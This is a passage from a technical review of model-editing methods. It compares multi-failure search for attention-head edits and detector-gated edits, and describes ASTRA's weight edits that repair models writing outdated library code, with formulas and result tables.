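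The two studies are hard to compare directly because one copies values from a matched donor run into models with billions of parameters, while the other steers a tiny model without a donor. Testing both kinds of edit on both failures would separate the effect of the method from the effect of the task. For the puzzle, the donor could be a run that succeeded on the same numbers. This explanation would gain support if copying worked only when the donor run had already found the decisive step.

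### Searching over many failures at once

The most direct way to widen a fix is to search for one set of edits that works on many failures. Instead of requiring a positive logit difference on one case, the search maximises the share of cases it corrects:

$$\max_{|S| \le k}\; \frac{1}{m}\,\#\{\,c : \mathrm{LD}_c(S) > 0\,\}$$

where $m$ is the number of failures, $\mathrm{LD}_c(S)$ is the logit difference on case $c$ after the edits in $S$, and $k$ is the largest permitted number of edits.

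Even a few additional cases make lucky finds much rarer. Suppose that an irrelevant set of heads has a 5% chance of correcting any given failure, which is about what random sets of eight achieved in some of Gupta and colleagues' models. Forward greedy search for eight of 1,024 heads tests 8,164 sets. The number of irrelevant sets that would correct every case is then, on average:

| Failures in the search | Irrelevant sets that correct all of them |
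|---|---|
| 1 | 408 |
| 2 | 20 |
| 3 | 1 |
| 4 | 0.05 |

This assumes that luck on one case is unrelated to luck on the next, so the cases should differ in both wording and correct answer. If the correct answer to all four failed cases is "Paris", an edit could fix them just by making "Paris" more likely.

The search also takes longer because it has to test each set on every failure. With 100 failures, testing the 8,164 sets takes 816,400 runs, or a little over two hours at 100 runs a second. One-shot ranking, which Gupta and colleagues used, needs far fewer runs.

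Pooling cases does not find the smallest set of edits for each one. If editing head A corrects one failure and editing head B corrects another, the pooled set contains both edits, although each case needs only one. A pooled average can also hide a group of failures that the edits never correct. If 90 of 100 cases have one cause and 10 have another, a set that corrects only the first kind scores 90%. Leaving out one kind of failure at a time, as Gupta and colleagues did with the cues, shows whether this has happened, if the experimenter can tell the kinds apart.

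### Editing only when a detector fires

A detector that decides when to apply a broad edit can limit its damage. Take the error rate $e$, fix rate $F$ and break rate $B$ as before. If the detector fires on a share $s$ of the wrong answers and a share $f$ of the right ones, and the edit works equally well on those as on the rest, the change in accuracy is

$$\Delta = e\,s\,F - (1-e)\,f\,B$$

Suppose 5% of answers are wrong, and the edit corrects 80% of the wrong answers but breaks half of the right ones. Applying it everywhere would lower accuracy by 43.5 percentage points. If the edit is applied only when a detector fires, and the detector fires on 90% of the wrong answers and 5% of the right ones, accuracy rises by 1.2 points. If the inputs change and the detector fires on 10% of the right answers, accuracy falls by 1.2 points instead. A fix that relies on a detector therefore generalises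 only as well as the detector, and CAST's losses on harmless neighbours show how easily a detector can fire on the wrong inputs.

Gupta and colleagues describe a possible detector for misleading cues, though they didn't use it to trigger an edit. It measures how strongly a chosen head attends to the letter of the cued option. Its AUROC was 0.91 or higher in five models and 0.87 in Llama, where a classifier trained on the outputs of random heads also scored 0.87. Its weaknesses are that it requires knowing which letter the cue suggests and that it partly reflects an answer the model is already forming.

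A more basic difficulty is that such a detector can detect that the model is following a cue but not that the cue is wrong. If used as a trigger, it would also fire when a user offers a correct hint.

Detecting a failure can still be useful when no edit corrects it. Nwadike and colleagues' classifiers predicted failure well, even though steering along the classifiers' directions didn't prevent it. A system could use such predictions to decide when to restart a problem or hand it to a stronger model.

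### Writing the change into the weights

The third way to widen a fix is to make it permanent. In *Mind the Gaps*, Gu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) repair models that write outdated code because programming libraries have changed since the models were trained. In their running example, the function `wait_for` no longer accepts a `loop` setting, but the model still supplies it. Their method, ASTRA, uses a description of the new interface and one correct solution to change the weights so that the model writes current code without the description.

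ASTRA follows a line of work that began with MINT (2023), also known as Neuron Patching. Both methods select MLP neurons by their effect on the output and derive each patch from the difference between the correct token and the one the model wrote. The main difference is that ASTRA corrects all the wrong tokens in a solution together.

#### The calculation for one token

An MLP neuron $j$ has an activation $k_j$, which depends on the input, and a fixed write vector $w_j$. It adds $k_j w_j$ to the residual stream. ASTRA changes only write vectors, so editing a neuron changes what it adds only on inputs that activate it.

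ASTRA finds where the model fails by running it over the correct solution and checking each token. It counts a token as failing if its logit is less than 5 above that of its strongest competitor. The shortfall is $\gamma$. For example, if the correct token is 1 behind, $\gamma$ is 6.

Let $c$ be the output direction of the correct token minus that of the competitor, and let $s$ be the scale by which the model divides the residual stream before the output. Changing the write vectors by $\delta w_j$ then raises the correct token's lead directly by

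$$\frac{1}{s}\sum_j k_j\,(c \cdot \delta w_j)$$

This has to equal $\gamma$. Many changes would do, and ASTRA chooses

$$\delta w_j = \lambda\, D_j\, k_j\, d, \qquad \lambda = \frac{s\,\gamma}{\sum_j D_j k_j^2}$$

Here $d$ is a direction that raises the lead by one unit while disturbing the logits of all tokens as little as possible. The factor $D_j$ is one divided by the neuron's average squared activation on a set of reference prompts. It protects unrelated behaviour by making only a small change to a neuron that is often active elsewhere.

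For example, two neurons could both have an activation of 2 on the failing token, with $\gamma = 6$ and $s = 1$. On the reference prompts, the first neuron's typical activation is 1 and the second's is 2.

| | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Lead gained | Typical disturbance elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| with protection | $2.4\,d$ | $0.6\,d$ | 6 | 2.7 |
| without protection | $1.5\,d$ | $1.5\,d$ | 6 | 3.4 |

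The disturbance is the square root of the summed squares of what each neuron adds on a typical reference prompt, in units of $d$. In this example, protection lowers the disturbance by a fifth without changing the correction. Protection treats neurons separately, so it can't account for neurons that tend to be active together, and it is based only on behaviour that the reference prompts bring out.

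#### Correcting a whole solution

A program has many tokens, and correcting one affects others that activate the same neurons. ASTRA therefore gives each failing token $t$ its own strength $\lambda_t$ and solves for all of them at once:

$$A\lambda = \gamma, \qquad A_{tu} = \frac{c_t \cdot d_u}{s_t}\sum_j D_j\,k_{j,t}\,k_{j,u}$$

The entry $A_{tu}$ is how much the correction for token $u$ changes the lead of token $t$. Because the corrections also affect later layers, the solution is approximate, and ASTRA repeats the calculation up to ten times on whatever still fails.

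It fits four differently worded versions of the prompt together. This is pooling over wordings of a single task. When Gu and colleagues removed one feature at a time, the share of programs that passed their tests fell as follows:

| Change to the method | Loss in percentage points |
|---|---|
| correct the tokens one after another | 34.2 |
| require a lead of 1 instead of 5 | 31.4 |
| fit one version of the prompt instead of four | 6.5 |

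The second row also matters for fix sets. A small lead on the search prompt disappears when the wording changes, and a search that stops as soon as the logit difference passes zero leaves almost no lead. Requiring a larger lead takes more edits but might make a fix set more robust.

ASTRA's repairs are sparse but far from minimal. The method edits up to 16 neurons for each token of the solution, so a 100-token program can involve 1,600, which is still under 1% of a model's MLP neurons. Gu and colleagues also found little overlap between the neurons most responsible for a wrong token and those that an unrestricted repair would change most. The two groups shared only 15–20% of their combined members, which is another reason not to assume that the neurons an attribution method identifies are the right ones to edit.

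#### Results on new prompts

The evaluation covers 622 Python tasks and 708 Rust tasks. The repaired model gets the original task without the description of the new interface, and its code must run and pass the tests. "Best other method" is the highest score among STAR (MINT's successor), AlphaEdit (which also edits weights by formula) and a small trained add-on.

| Model | Tasks | Unrepaired | Best other method | ASTRA |
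|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniCPM5-1B | Python | 7.4% | 25.1% | 40.2% |
| MiniCPM5-1B | Rust | 6.2% | 45.2% | 77.1% |
| OpenCoder-8B | Python | 17.4% | 39.7% | 61.9% |
| OpenCoder-8B | Rust | 37.1% | 64.0% | 90.8% |
| OxCoder-9B | Python | 20.3% | 45.2% | 47.3% |
| OxCoder-9B | Rust | 32.5% | 74.3% | 82.8% |

Only the lead on OxCoder's Python tasks is small enough to be due to chance. The repair also doesn't depend on one wording of the prompt. When the researchers replaced the test prompts with a terse specification unlike any of the four versions used for the repair, ASTRA's average on a third of the tasks rose from 64.7% to 70.9%, while the unrepaired models' average fell from 17.4% to 13.6%. A repair takes 2.7 seconds on average.

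A repair may still be specific to one task. Each repair uses a reference solution to a rephrased version of the task in the test, so a model that had only learned to reproduce this solution would pass. To show that the model has learned the new interface, one would have to test it on a different programming task that needs the same function. Gu and colleagues don't report such a test. Zavattari and colleagues did test their trained add-on on new cases, and it met their criteria in only one of five model families.

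To measure side effects, Gu and colleagues repaired the models' failures on single problems from HumanEval, a set of short Python exercises, and compared predictions on 32 other problems before and after. Next-token accuracy changed by less than one percentage point in all three models. Similarity to the reference solutions, measured by overlapping sequences of words, fell by 0.1% and 2.0% in the two larger models and by 4.1% in the small one. The models predicted each token from the correct solution's preceding tokens, so these figures don't show whether programs they write on their own would still run.

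Gu and colleagues started every repair from the original weights, so the results don't show what happens when hundreds of repairs accumulate in one model. They also don't cover the cases most similar to the repaired one. For example, a programmer maintaining code for the older library still needs `loop`, and a model that no longer suggests it anywhere will be wrong for that user.
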